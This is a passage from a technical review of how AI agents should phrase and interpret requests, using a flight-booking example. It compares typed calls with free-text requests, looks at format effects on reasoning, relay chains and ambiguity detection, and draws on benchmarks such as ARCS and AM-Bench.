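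Both experiments are limited to a single message and to tools that take no parameters. In the flight example, they would test whether an agent chooses to book a seat or hold a fare, but not whether it enters 8 or 15 December. Entering the wrong date is at least as serious for an airline as choosing the wrong tool, and a list of YES and NO answers cannot specify a date. If the model stated the date in a sentence, the harness would have to interpret that sentence, which brings back the problem of ambiguity in natural language.

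Tests on newer models do include parameters, but they compare JSON with code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports results for 14 models, including the GPT-5.6 family and Claude Sonnet 5, on 309 tasks that require both the right functions and the right parameters. Eleven did at least as well calling tools with code as with JSON, and two GPT-5.6 models scored 10.6 points higher with code. On tasks that need several parallel calls, however, code scored 14.1 points lower on average. JSON is therefore not always the best output format, even for recent models, but code is hardly closer than JSON to ordinary language.

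### Whether format restrictions harm reasoning

One explanation Johnson and colleagues give for their result is that producing JSON takes effort away from the task. This idea goes back to a dispute that began in 2024. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on reasoning and classification, with and without formats such as JSON. Reasoning scores generally fell as the format became stricter, while classification scores often improved, perhaps because the format limited the possible answers.

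Some of the drop occurred because the model gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. This happened in every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode on a task that involved joining the last letters of several names.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, argued that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. One of the JSON-mode prompts included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. He reran three reasoning tasks with better prompts on Llama 3 8B, one of the original models, and structured output scored slightly higher on all three. With the same prompt requesting JSON, the model scored 77% on the last-letter task when software forced its output to fit the format, and 73% without that enforcement. Kurt has an interest in the result because he writes for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, but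 he published his code, and the fault in the original prompt is easy to see.

Later experiments controlled the prompts more carefully and still found that requiring a format made some models less accurate. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic. Requiring a format lowered average accuracy by 1 to 9 points in each of the six models with downloadable weights. Most of this loss appeared when the prompt only asked for the format, without software forcing the output to comply. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format, and did slightly better on some tasks.

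*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this, because Claude Haiku 4.5's score on hard mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. The size of the form largely explains the difference. Fan's JSON instructions ran to 1,774 characters and asked for a restatement of the problem, likely pitfalls, a check on each step and an alternative method. Haiku ran out of space in 49% of its replies. With four times as much space, it scored 84.0%, and with a short form that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, it did about as well as in free text.

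The same long form barely lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score at first, and Fan concluded that stronger models have capacity to spare for formatting. Other results make this conclusion less certain. In a separate batch of runs, Sonnet scored 93% with the long form, but only 60% and 63% in later repeats. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's side. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, but with 133 problems that difference could be due to chance.

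Researchers disagree much less about the remedy than about the size of the harm. The remedy is to let the model reason freely and format its answer afterwards. In Fan's tests, this method recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues tried a similar method on their open-weight models, and accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and got significantly worse in only 2. Accuracy fell most when the model had no room to reason. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer as a function call, it filled in the fields without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

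Recent closed models lose little or no performance when they fill in a short form, provided that they can reason first. Small and open-weight models are more likely to do worse, and long forms can hurt the performance of even capable models. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their figures to function calling, where the format also determines what counts as a correct call. Filling in four fields to book a flight is also much easier than competition mathematics. These results suggest that the airline should keep its schema short and flat, as Rosenberg and White propose, and that the calling agent's developers should let the model reason before it makes the call. Neither step requires the airline to accept bookings in ordinary language.

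### Choosing a form for each kind of task

The Mannheim results give some support for using ordinary language in open searches, where the user has not decided on every requirement. A mistake in such a search also does little harm. The gain in the Mannheim results may come from the shared result format, so an airline that offers this kind of search should also return its results in standard typed fields.

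For an exact lookup, the scores of 0.92 and 0.90 are too close to favour either form. A typed call makes more sense if the calling agent already has the flight number and date, because putting them into a sentence only adds a risk that the service will misread them.

There are no scores for free-text requests to change a booking, so they can't be compared with typed ones. The cart and checkout results show that agents can usually complete typed purchases in simulated shops, but Steiner and colleagues do not score adding to a cart separately from paying. The case for treating reversible and irreversible changes differently therefore rests on the consequences of a mistake. If a service agent holds a fare for the wrong Tuesday, the calling agent can release it as long as the reply includes the date, but seeing the date doesn't help once the service agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. With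 a typed call, the calling agent's software can check the date, airport and price limit against the user's instructions before sending the request.

In the table, "data" marks cells that rest on the Mannheim scores, and "reasoning" marks cells that no experiment here has tested.

| Kind of task | Flight example | Request in ordinary language | Typed call | Suggested form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open search | Find a flight that is not too expensive | Data: F1 of 0.66 on vague searches | Data: F1 of 0.59 on vague searches | Data, but weak: ordinary language, with results in typed fields |
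| Exact lookup | Get today's price for a known flight | Data: F1 of 0.92 on specific searches | Data: F1 of 0.90 on specific searches | Reasoning: typed if the agent has the exact values, since the scores are nearly equal |
| Reversible change | Hold a fare for 24 hours | Reasoning: tolerable if the reply states exactly what the service did | Data: F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on cart and checkout tasks combined | Reasoning: typed by default |
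| Irreversible change | Buy a non-refundable ticket | Reasoning: avoid, because a misreading may surface only after payment | Data: the same combined scores, from simulated shops | Reasoning: typed, with the values checked before sending |

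## Wording a request for the agent that will read it

If an airline accepts searches in ordinary language, the calling agent has to decide how to word them, usually without knowing which model will read them. Yang and colleagues tested whether a sender can estimate the chance of a misreading before sending a request, and whether rewording the request can lower that chance.

### Prospective interpretation risk

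Yang and colleagues treat a request as a chain:

```text
intended task → message → task the receiver reconstructs → action
```

Prospective interpretation risk is the probability that a given receiver makes an interpretation error, estimated before the message goes out:

```text
risk = P(reconstructed task differs from intended task | message, intended task, context, receiver)
```

The context is the information the sender has about the task, and the receiver is a model with a particular configuration. Because the risk depends on the receiver, even an ambiguous sentence can be low-risk. If an airline's agent always takes "next Tuesday" to mean the Tuesday of the following week, and the user meant that too, the agent will get the date right.

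Nobody can directly observe the task a model reconstructs from a message, so Yang and colleagues used a multiple-choice test, called a probe, as a stand-in. In a separate call, the receiving model sees the message and picks the description that best matches the requested task. The options are the intended task, one similar task, and "None of these/unclear". Any choice other than the intended task counts as an error. The researchers repeated the probe with different wordings and option orders and used the error rate as their measure of risk.

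### How the method picks a wording

The full method has five steps:

1. **Learn the risks.** The researchers send the same messages to several known models and record each model's probe errors. They use these records to train a small predictor of how often each model will misread a given message.
2. **Infer the receiver.** When the sender faces an unidentified receiver, it looks at that receiver's past answers to a set of test tasks. From these it estimates the probability that the receiver is each of the known models.
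3. **Rewrite.** A language model produces four new versions of the message, with instructions to fix the features that predict the most errors, such as not stating what the answer should contain.
4. **Reject changed tasks.** A separate call checks that each version keeps the same operation, target, scope, constraints, conditions and required output. The checking model does not see the risk scores, so it has no reason to favour a low-risk version that changes the task.
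5. **Send the lowest-risk version.** The sender averages each version's risk over the possible receivers, weighted by their probabilities. The original message always stays in the running.

For example, suppose the receiver has a 70% chance of being model A and a 30% chance of being model B. If one wording has a 2% risk with A and a 10% risk with B, its average risk is 4.4%. A wording with a 3% risk for both is better, even though it is slightly worse for A, the more likely model.

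### What the experiments found

The tests used short factual questions from six public collections and five open-weight models. In the first experiment, each model received the same 6,629 questions. Probe errors ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron. Much of Nemotron's excess came from the test format, because the model chose wrongly in 24.5% of probes that listed the intended task last but in less than 5% of the others. Without those probes, the most error-prone model still made 3.8 times as many errors as the least error-prone.

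The second experiment tested whether these errors could be predicted. Giving the predictor information about the receiver cut calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual error rates, by 68%, from 0.032 to 0.010. Most of this gain came from learning how error-prone each model is in general. A predictor that ignored the receiver achieved 93% of the gain once a simple correction was applied for each model. Knowing the receiver barely helped to predict which messages a given model would misread. A language model that judged only whether a message was ambiguous predicted these misreadings little better than chance, so a sender can't rely on asking a model whether the wording is clear.

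Identifying the receiver was difficult. In the third experiment, accuracy after 20 past answers was 29.0%, compared with 20% for guessing at random among the five models.

The fourth experiment tested rewriting on 1,579 new questions. The original messages had a probe error rate of 4.16%, and a generic rewrite for clarity lowered it only to 3.85%. The full method lowered it to 2.31%, 44% below the original and 40% below the generic rewrite. In the last experiment, the sender could first ask the receiver a test question when the expected gain justified it. This lowered the probe error rate only from 3.84% to 3.79%.

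### The repair that helped every receiver

Most of the gain from rewriting came from keeping the question as it is and adding a line that states the required output. For "Who designed this building?", the line could be "Give the name of the person who designed it." Of the messages the full method changed, 97% had this form. Of the generic rewrites, 95% still did not state the output, which helps explain why they achieved so little.

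Because the same repair worked for all five models, identifying the receiver hardly mattered. When the sender treated all five as equally likely, only 2 of 7,895 choices changed. Yang and colleagues prove that the value of knowing the receiver is the expected loss from the best single wording minus the expected loss from using the best wording for each receiver. If one wording is best for every receiver, the difference is zero, however much their error rates differ.

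Yang and colleagues also tested the repair as a fixed rule, without receiver information or risk scores. Across three of the models, the rule lowered probe errors from 3.45% to 2.47%, slightly below the 2.61% they got by choosing rewrites by predicted risk. When they added Nemotron and used a smaller set of questions, choosing by risk did better, with an error rate of 3.01% compared with 3.21% for the rule. A sender without information about the receiver therefore loses little by following the fixed rule.

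The added line can itself mislead. An early version of the rewriting instructions led the rewriter to copy words such as "kind" and "attribute" into some messages. One model, gpt-oss, took these words literally, and on questions that asked for a value, its probe errors were 2.65 points higher than with the original messages.

### How far the results reach

The method assumes that the receiver belongs to a pool of models that the sender's developers have already tested. An airline's service agent would probably be outside that pool, and the airline could change the agent's model or instructions at any time. The fixed rule avoids both problems because it does not depend on the receiver.

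A more basic limitation is that the probe does not observe how the receiver interprets the message while carrying out the task. Seeing the options may also change how the model reads the message. In one check of actual answers from four models, the share that followed only the intended task rose from 95.3% with the original messages to 96.7% with the full method, including its test questions. Although misreadings fell in the rewriting experiment, the share of wrong answers fell only from 59.3% to 58.3%, which suggests that most wrong answers had other causes.

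In the test closest to a booking interface, the models chose an operation and its arguments in a fixed interface, and Yang and colleagues compared those choices with the models' probe answers. These answers predicted the chosen operation slightly less well than simply assuming that the model would do what the sender intended. The reductions in probe errors are therefore weak evidence that an airline's agent would book the right flight more often.

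### Templates for stating intent

Prompt templates extend the idea of stating the output to a whole list of things a request should include. Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, compared three of them:

- **5W3H** asks for the what, why, who, when and where of a task, and for how to do it, how much, and how the result should feel.
- **CO-STAR** asks for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format.
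- **RISEN** asks for role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing constraints.

The experiment covered 60 writing tasks, such as a travel guide to Tokyo, in Chinese, English and Japanese. Another model scored how well each output matched the user's likely intent, on a scale from 1 to 5. The three templates scored 4.93, 4.98 and 4.98, so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected a difference between them. Without a template, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest of the three models and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest. Structured prompts raised Gemini's score by about 1.0 point and Claude's by about 0.2. Longer templates did not always help, as GPT-4o did worse in Japanese with 5W3H than with a one-sentence prompt.

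An AI system generated the 5W3H prompts in this comparison by expanding the user's one sentence into all eight fields. In a separate study with 50 people, such prompts reduced the average number of rounds to finish a task from 4.05 to 1.62, and 82% of users changed at most two fields. Peng is affiliated with the company whose platform generated the expansions, and one judge model gave all the scores in the main experiment.

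Automatically expanding a request is riskier for a booking than for a travel guide. If the system guesses the wrong audience for a guide, the user can ask for another draft. In a booking request, an invented price limit would look like the user's own. A calling agent can use a template as a checklist, but it should leave a field empty if it doesn't have the information.

### Sending facts instead of conclusions

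A calling agent also has to decide whether to send the facts it knows or only its conclusions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which conclusions are useless. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can report only a 50% chance that the order is right. Combining these reports still gives 50%, whereas the two facts together would show whether the order is right.

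Chu and Shen measure this loss as how much more uncertainty remains when agents share their probability estimates than when they share all their evidence. In the connector example, the loss is one bit, the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. In a fuller test that also covered capacity and temperature limits, sharing probability estimates led to the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications did so in all 60.

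Sharing only conclusions can be enough when each agent has independent evidence about the same thing. Three agents with separate, imperfect sensor readings of one machine could combine their probabilities without losing anything. The flight request is more like the connector example, because the calling agent knows when the user has to be in Manhattan and the service agent knows when flights land. If the calling agent sends only "probably the 15th", the service agent can't tell whether an overnight flight that lands on the morning of the 16th would be too late.

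Sending everything can also cause errors. In another test, one agent had an error code and another had a table with a service decision for each code. When the reading model received all 1,024 table entries in compressed form, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when the table's owner knew the code and sent only the relevant entry. It also answered all 25 from the full table when it had eight times as much room to reason, so the full message contained enough information but was harder to use. Similarly, a calling agent should send the meeting that affects the flight and leave out the rest of the calendar.

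### Requests that pass through several agents

A request may pass through other agents, such as a travel agency's, before it reaches the airline. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured how much information survives such a relay. Each test message was a brief with 12 invented facts, such as a deadline or the owner of a support ticket. One agent rewrote the brief in a set format, then five more rewrote it in turn, each seeing only the previous version. Recall is the share of 12 questions that a strong model then answered correctly from the final message.

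The study compared five formats and two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives results for the 50 briefs that both models relayed.

| Format | How it might carry one fact | Strong model: recall after six rewrites | Small model: points lost from first to sixth rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Felix Okafor owns the ticket. | 0.998 | 21.8 |
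| Prose with an instruction to keep every fact verbatim | The ticket owner is Felix Okafor. | 1.000 | 14.5 |
| JSON with six fixed keys | "people": "ticket owner: Felix Okafor" | 0.997 | 4.7 |
| Triples | ticket \| owner \| Felix Okafor | 0.985 | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | ticket_owner: Felix Okafor | 0.977 | 14.2 |

With the strong model, recall was at least 0.973 in every format across all 100 briefs. When instructed to keep every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly, the model wrote prose that matched JSON on recall and used 26% fewer tokens per message. The model did much more hidden reasoning when it wrote JSON, so this prose reduced billed output by about 63%.

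The format mattered much more with the small model. After six rewrites, recall ranged from 0.612 for triples to 0.817 for prose with the instruction. The small model lost many facts when it first turned the brief into JSON, but few afterwards. Its recall after one rewrite was 0.800 for JSON, compared with 0.962 for prose with the instruction. If both trends continued, JSON would overtake prose after nine or ten rewrites, but Zeng did not test chains that long. Prose with the instruction is the better choice for a request that passes through two or three agents.

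None of the formats corrected errors. Zeng replaced the owner's name with a wrong one after the third rewrite by the small model, and the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format (97% for JSON). No agent could have worked out the right name, because nothing else in the message indicated it. The same would be true of a wrong date in a flight request.

### Why another relay study found a collapse

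An earlier experiment seems to show that relays destroy information even with a capable model. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 multiple-choice questions. The paper's first version, from March 2026, reports that a single agent answered 90.7% correctly, while a chain of five answered 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

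The instructions explain most of the difference. In Zeng's relay, every agent had to pass on the complete brief. In the prose chains that Ao and colleagues tested, the first agent had to analyse the question without answering it, and later agents never saw the question. In the published prompt, the first agent was told to identify what the question was about and which fields of knowledge were relevant. It was not told to repeat the question or the four possible answers, so the next agent may have had to pick a letter without knowing what the letters stood for.

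The pattern of the losses supports this explanation. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents and was 43.5% with three, so nearly three quarters of the total fall came with the first handoff. Analysis alone does not seem to be the cause. When Zeng had each agent analyse the brief before passing it on in full, messages grew by between 24% and 53%, but recall changed by less than two points. However, the two studies used different models and tasks. A more direct test would repeat the chain from Ao and colleagues with an instruction to pass on the question word for word.

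The mathematics in Ao and colleagues' paper fits both results. It shows that agents who only pass along the same information cannot, on average, beat an ideal decision-maker who sees all of it. Under a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, the loss from one handoff is:

```text
I(answer; previous message | new message)
```

The loss at each step is the information about the answer that the previous message contained and the new one lacks. It is zero if the new message keeps everything relevant, and the losses add up along the chain. A single poor summary can therefore lose far more than a long chain of faithful copies.

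Ao and colleagues also report that a chain did better when agents passed on four probabilities, one for each answer, than when they passed on prose. On 50 questions, chains of three agents were 75.2% accurate with probabilities and 58.1% accurate with prose. But the first agent in the probability chain could in effect answer the question, which the instructions for the prose chain forbade, so the gap cannot show that numbers are a better format than prose.

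### Rewording the flight request

None of these studies tested bookings, so applying them to the flight request involves some guesswork. Suppose the user's calendar shows a meeting in Manhattan at 10:00 on 16 December, and the calling agent wants to search before it buys anything. It could send this message:

```text
Task: Find flights for the request below. Do not book or hold anything.

The user's request, word for word:
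"Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday, nothing too expensive."

The user made this request in Los Angeles on Saturday 5 December 2026. They have a meeting in Manhattan at 10:00 on Wednesday 16 December 2026, and they have not given a price limit.

Return up to ten flights. For each one, give both airports, the local dates and times of departure and arrival, the total price in US dollars including taxes, the price of a checked bag, and whether the ticket is refundable.

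If you pass this request to another agent, include every line unchanged.
```

The first line is necessary because the user's sentence begins with "Book", which a service agent could act on. The required output applies the repair that worked for all five models in the rewriting experiment. It also includes the total price, so that no one mistakes a base fare for the full cost. Stating the meeting as a fact lets the service agent compare it with arrival times. The last line follows Zeng's instruction to keep every fact.

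A generic rewrite might instead read "Please find an affordable flight from Los Angeles to JFK on Tuesday 8 December." This specifies the airport and the date without asking the user, although it looks clearer. Yang and colleagues' method checks whether a rewrite changes the task. It should reject this one if the user meant the 15th, but it can do so only if the sender knows the intended date. In their experiments, the benchmark supplied the intended task, so the sender always knew it. The calling agent does not know which Tuesday the user meant, so it has to keep the user's own words until it finds out.

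## Finding what a request leaves open

An agent has to notice that the flight request leaves the date open before it can look up the date or ask. Models often miss such gaps. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how deep research agents, which search for sources and write up an answer, respond to queries that lack key information. Most often, they answered without recognising the gap. When they did recognise it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking the user.

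*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity. The wording of an ambiguous request supports more than one reading, but nothing in a request marks what was left out, and a model can silently assume a value for it. The missing airline preference that Fleming and colleagues describe is easy to spot only because the receiver already knows that a booking involves a choice of airline. The receiver should therefore start with a list of the information the action needs and check which items the request doesn't supply.

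### A procedure for the receiver

The receiver can work through a request in four steps:

1. List everything the action needs, including optional details that would change the result.
2. Mark each item as stated, ambiguous or missing, and note the words or data behind every item marked as stated.
3. Go back through the request and check that every phrase has a place in the list.
4. Look for constraints that the user would expect the service to respect but did not mention.

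Suppose the airline's service agent receives only the sentence "Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday, nothing too expensive." After the first two steps, its list might look like this:

| Item | Words in the request | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Book" | Stated |
| Passenger | "me" | Stated, if the account identifies the user |
| Origin | None | Missing |
| Destination airport | "New York" | Ambiguous: JFK, LaGuardia or Newark |
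| Date | "next Tuesday" | Ambiguous: 8 or 15 December |
| One-way or return | "a flight" | Ambiguous |
| Price limit | "nothing too expensive" | Ambiguous: no clear boundary |
| Cabin and bags | None | Missing |
| Refundable or not | None | Missing |

The third step catches phrases that the service cannot use. If the booking tool had no price field, "nothing too expensive" would have no row in the table, and the agent could drop it without causing an error. In database research, *ABISS* (2026) classifies a question with this kind of gap as unanswerable rather than ambiguous, because the database lacks the tables or columns needed to express it.

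### Ambiguity types from database questions

Databases are the best-studied service that people query in ordinary language. Text-to-SQL systems translate a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A system that misinterprets the question can still produce a valid query and a plausible table of results.

*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies these ambiguities both by their source in the language (the meaning of a word or the structure of the sentence) and by what they affect in the database (the choice of column, table, value or computation). The table below illustrates each category with examples from *ARCS*, *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

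| What is ambiguous | Database question | Flight request |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | "New York": the city or the state | "New York": the city or one of its airports |
| Sentence structure | "$150 wellness programs and day spas": the price applies to both or only to the programs | "Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday": fly on Tuesday or make the booking on Tuesday |
| Column | "Oldest user": by age or by registration date | "Tuesday": the departure date or the arrival date |
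| Table | "Ranked 2": a position or a rank, held in different tables | "Too expensive": compared with public fares or an employer's negotiated fares |
| Value | "High transaction amount": above what figure | "Next Tuesday": 8 or 15 December |
| Computation | "Users by registration date": sort, group or filter them | "Nothing too expensive": remove fares above a limit or pick the cheapest |

A phrase can belong to one language category and one database category at once. Whether it is ambiguous also depends on the data. Hu and colleagues point out that "New York" has only one reading in a database that stores cities but not states, and that a precise phrase can become ambiguous if several columns hold similar information. If an airline flies only to Newark, a request for a flight to "New York" leaves no choice of airport.

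Researchers disagree about which unstated details count as ambiguity. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes cases where the intent is clear but the implementation is not, such as how many decimal places to report. Hu and colleagues object that counting details like rounding would make nearly every question ambiguous, so they give the model written conventions for them in advance. An airline could do the same by publishing that prices include taxes, times are local, and bookings are in economy without a checked bag unless otherwise requested. The service agent could then focus on resolving ambiguity about the airport and the date.

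### How well models list ambiguities

ARCS also tests whether models can find every ambiguity in a question. To create its 311 tasks, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 draft questions about six databases, picked realistic ones, and worked out all the valid readings by hand, which took about 2.5 hours per question. GPT-6 Sol found all the ambiguities and all their readings in 41% of tasks, but its list was exactly right, with nothing extra, in only 9%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting found everything in 61% of tasks but added at least one false ambiguity every time. No model's list was exactly right in more than 14% of tasks.

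Finding the ambiguities was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Sol wrote the right query in 75% of tasks when it was given the correct readings, but in 52% when it had to find the ambiguities itself and ask a simulated user about them.

Models reported false ambiguities for several reasons. Some questioned a condition that the wording had already settled. Others did not look at the data closely enough, for example by treating "year" as completely open when the database had tables only for 2022 and 2023. Models also listed the same reading twice in different words. The ambiguities they missed were often about computation, such as whether to sort or filter.

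A list of ambiguity types may not help much with real requests. When Hu and colleagues gave o4-mini such a list, its accuracy rose from 52% to 80% on AMBROSIA, an older benchmark built around a few predefined types. On ARCS, whose questions were not limited to a few predefined types, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 42% to 46%, and GPT-4.1's fell slightly. This is a reason to start from what the particular action needs and use the list as a second check.

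### Checking fields against a schema

The simplest way to detect a gap is to compare the request with the action's typed schema, which reliably catches a required field left empty. The check fails when the model fills the gap with an invented value. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent picks Apple, looks up its symbol and adds AAPL. When the user later specifies Zeta Corp, the agent adds that stock too, but Apple stays on the list. A schema check would not have caught the agent's guess, because AAPL is a valid symbol.

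This is why the second step of the procedure requires the words or data behind each stated value. Code can check whether a quoted phrase appears in the request, which would have exposed the invented company. But "next Tuesday" would pass as evidence for either date, because code cannot check whether a phrase supports the value.

### Comparing several readings

A second method is to generate several readings of the request and see whether they lead to different actions. Simply running the model several times often doesn't work. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, note that models tend to commit to one reading without mentioning the others, and that answers sampled in parallel often differ very little. They trained a small model to write its readings one after another, so that it could take the earlier ones into account. The training rewarded recall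 on ambiguous requests and precision on clear ones:

```text
recall    = correct answers found / all correct answers
precision = correct answers found / all answers given
```

Rewarding recall encourages the model to find every valid reading, and rewarding precision discourages it from inventing alternatives when there is only one.

Yin and colleagues get different readings without extra training. Their system, Adversarial Intent Resolution (AIR), works as follows:

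1. One agent gives the most likely reading and a confidence score.
2. A second agent sees that reading and tries to find a reasonable alternative.
3. The system turns both readings into SQL and runs the queries.
4. If the results differ, the system treats the request as ambiguous. If they match, it drops one of the readings.

The question about $150 wellness programs and day spas returned two rows when the price applied to both and six when it applied only to the programs. The system could show the user this difference.

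AIR was tested on 440 AMBROSIA questions, of which 131 were ambiguous. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with access to the database's structure but not its contents, it had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.66. The same model had a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.54 when the prompt only asked for several readings. Saparina and Lapata's trained model, which could see the full contents, did better than AIR on both measures.

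The method can miss an ambiguity if the second agent doesn't generate the right alternative. It can also raise a false alarm when two readings give different results but only one is reasonable. AIR also deliberately ignores readings that give the same result on the current data. That makes sense for a one-off question, but a misreading that is harmless today could matter for a later question.

A booking service can't buy two tickets to compare them, but it can write out the typed call for each reading of a request and compare the calls before sending either one. This would reveal the difference between 8 and 15 December, and between one airport and three, but it would also flag differences that don't matter to the user.

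### Using the model's confidence

The third method treats low confidence as a sign that something is unclear. One common measure is semantic entropy, which *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes among six that it compares. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how evenly they are spread across the groups:

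```text
entropy = −Σ p × log2(p)
```

Here p is the probability of each group. If half the answers give 8 December and half give 15 December, the entropy is 1 bit. If every answer gives 8 December, the entropy is zero, even if the user meant the 15th. Low entropy therefore shows that the model is consistent, but not that the request has only one reading. High entropy can also be misleading, because it may arise when the model doesn't know the answer to a clear question.

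AIR has a similar weakness. If the first agent is at least 95% confident that its reading is the only reasonable one, the system doesn't look for another. This saves computation, but it leaves a confident misreading of "next Tuesday" unchallenged.

### Looking for unstated constraints

None of these methods reliably finds a rule that the user never mentioned. The schema may have no field for the rule, and every interpretation the model generates may break it. The receiver has to look for such rules in the user's circumstances and in the consequences of the action.

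*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent has to connect the AirPods, switch on mono audio so that each earbud plays both stereo channels, and centre the balance, which is already set to one side. The user mentions neither setting, but the agent can find both if it looks.

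The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of tasks. This is weak evidence of how often agents fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and the agents couldn't ask questions. The analysis of 156 partly successful attempts is more useful. One of the main problems in those attempts was that agents acted without first checking the calendar, connected devices or existing settings.

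The four categories in the study can guide a similar search by an airline:

- Unstated goals: does the user's calendar or itinerary show when they need to arrive?
- Irreversible harm: would the purchase be non-refundable, or would it cancel another booking?
- Privacy: would the agent send passport or payment details to a company the user hasn't chosen?
- Accessibility: does the user's profile include a need for wheelchair assistance or a step-free connection?

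The service agent may not have access to this information, in which case the calling agent has to do part of the search.

### AM-Bench: six kinds of gap

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how different gaps in a request affect an agent's work. They adapted 48 tasks, including scheduling meetings, setting file permissions and preparing sales reports, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a fully specified version and six versions with a gap, where information about the goal, the context or the constraints is either ambiguous or missing.

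For example, one task is to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the task is to produce "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location but no task. In the sales report task, the full version identifies the authoritative data source. The ambiguous version refers only to "available task sources", and the version with missing context omits the guidance on sources and on submitting the report.

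The researchers ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Completion means the agent produced the intended result through the required steps. Compliance means it kept to the constraints of the fully specified task, and success requires both. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent asked for information or permission.

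| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
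| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing, since an agent can't know that it should count lines if nobody tells it to. Some agents showed good judgement by asking a question and stopping when they got no reply, but many stopped without asking. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex left 112 runs unfinished without breaking a constraint, and it asked for clarification in only 55 of them.

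Unclear context also reduced completion, and it increased token use more than any other kind of gap. Agents used 69% more tokens than when the task was fully specified, possibly because they spent more effort comparing data sources.

When constraints were missing, by contrast, agents finished as often as with full instructions but complied in only 4.7% of runs, and every run that finished broke at least one constraint. The compliance rate here measures how often agents kept a rule they were never told. In the meeting task, the full version forbids the agent to open certain protected profiles and validation files. The version with missing constraints drops this rule, removes the warnings from the tool descriptions, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent could therefore fail the compliance check by following this instruction.

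The 4.7% is therefore not evidence that agents ignore obvious limits. The 98.7% compliance when the instructions stated the constraints is more informative. The agents could follow stated rules, but rarely worked out unstated ones or asked about them. A service that relies on unwritten rules should state them in its instructions and tool descriptions, and enforce the important ones in code.

### Who asks in AM-Bench

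The harness made a large difference to how often agents asked for clarification. Averaged over the six kinds of gap, the rates were:

| Harness | Runs with a clarification request |
|---|---|
| NullClaw | 26.6% |
| Codex | 10.7% |
| NanoBot | 9.5% |
| OpenClaw | 8.5% |

NullClaw accounts for nearly all of this difference, and its effect depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). So developers can't assume that a harness that makes one model ask more often will do the same for others.

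Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For each run in which the agent asked, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few agents had asked. The estimate assumes that the user's answer would supply all the missing information.

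### UnderSpecBench: the wrong target and too much scope

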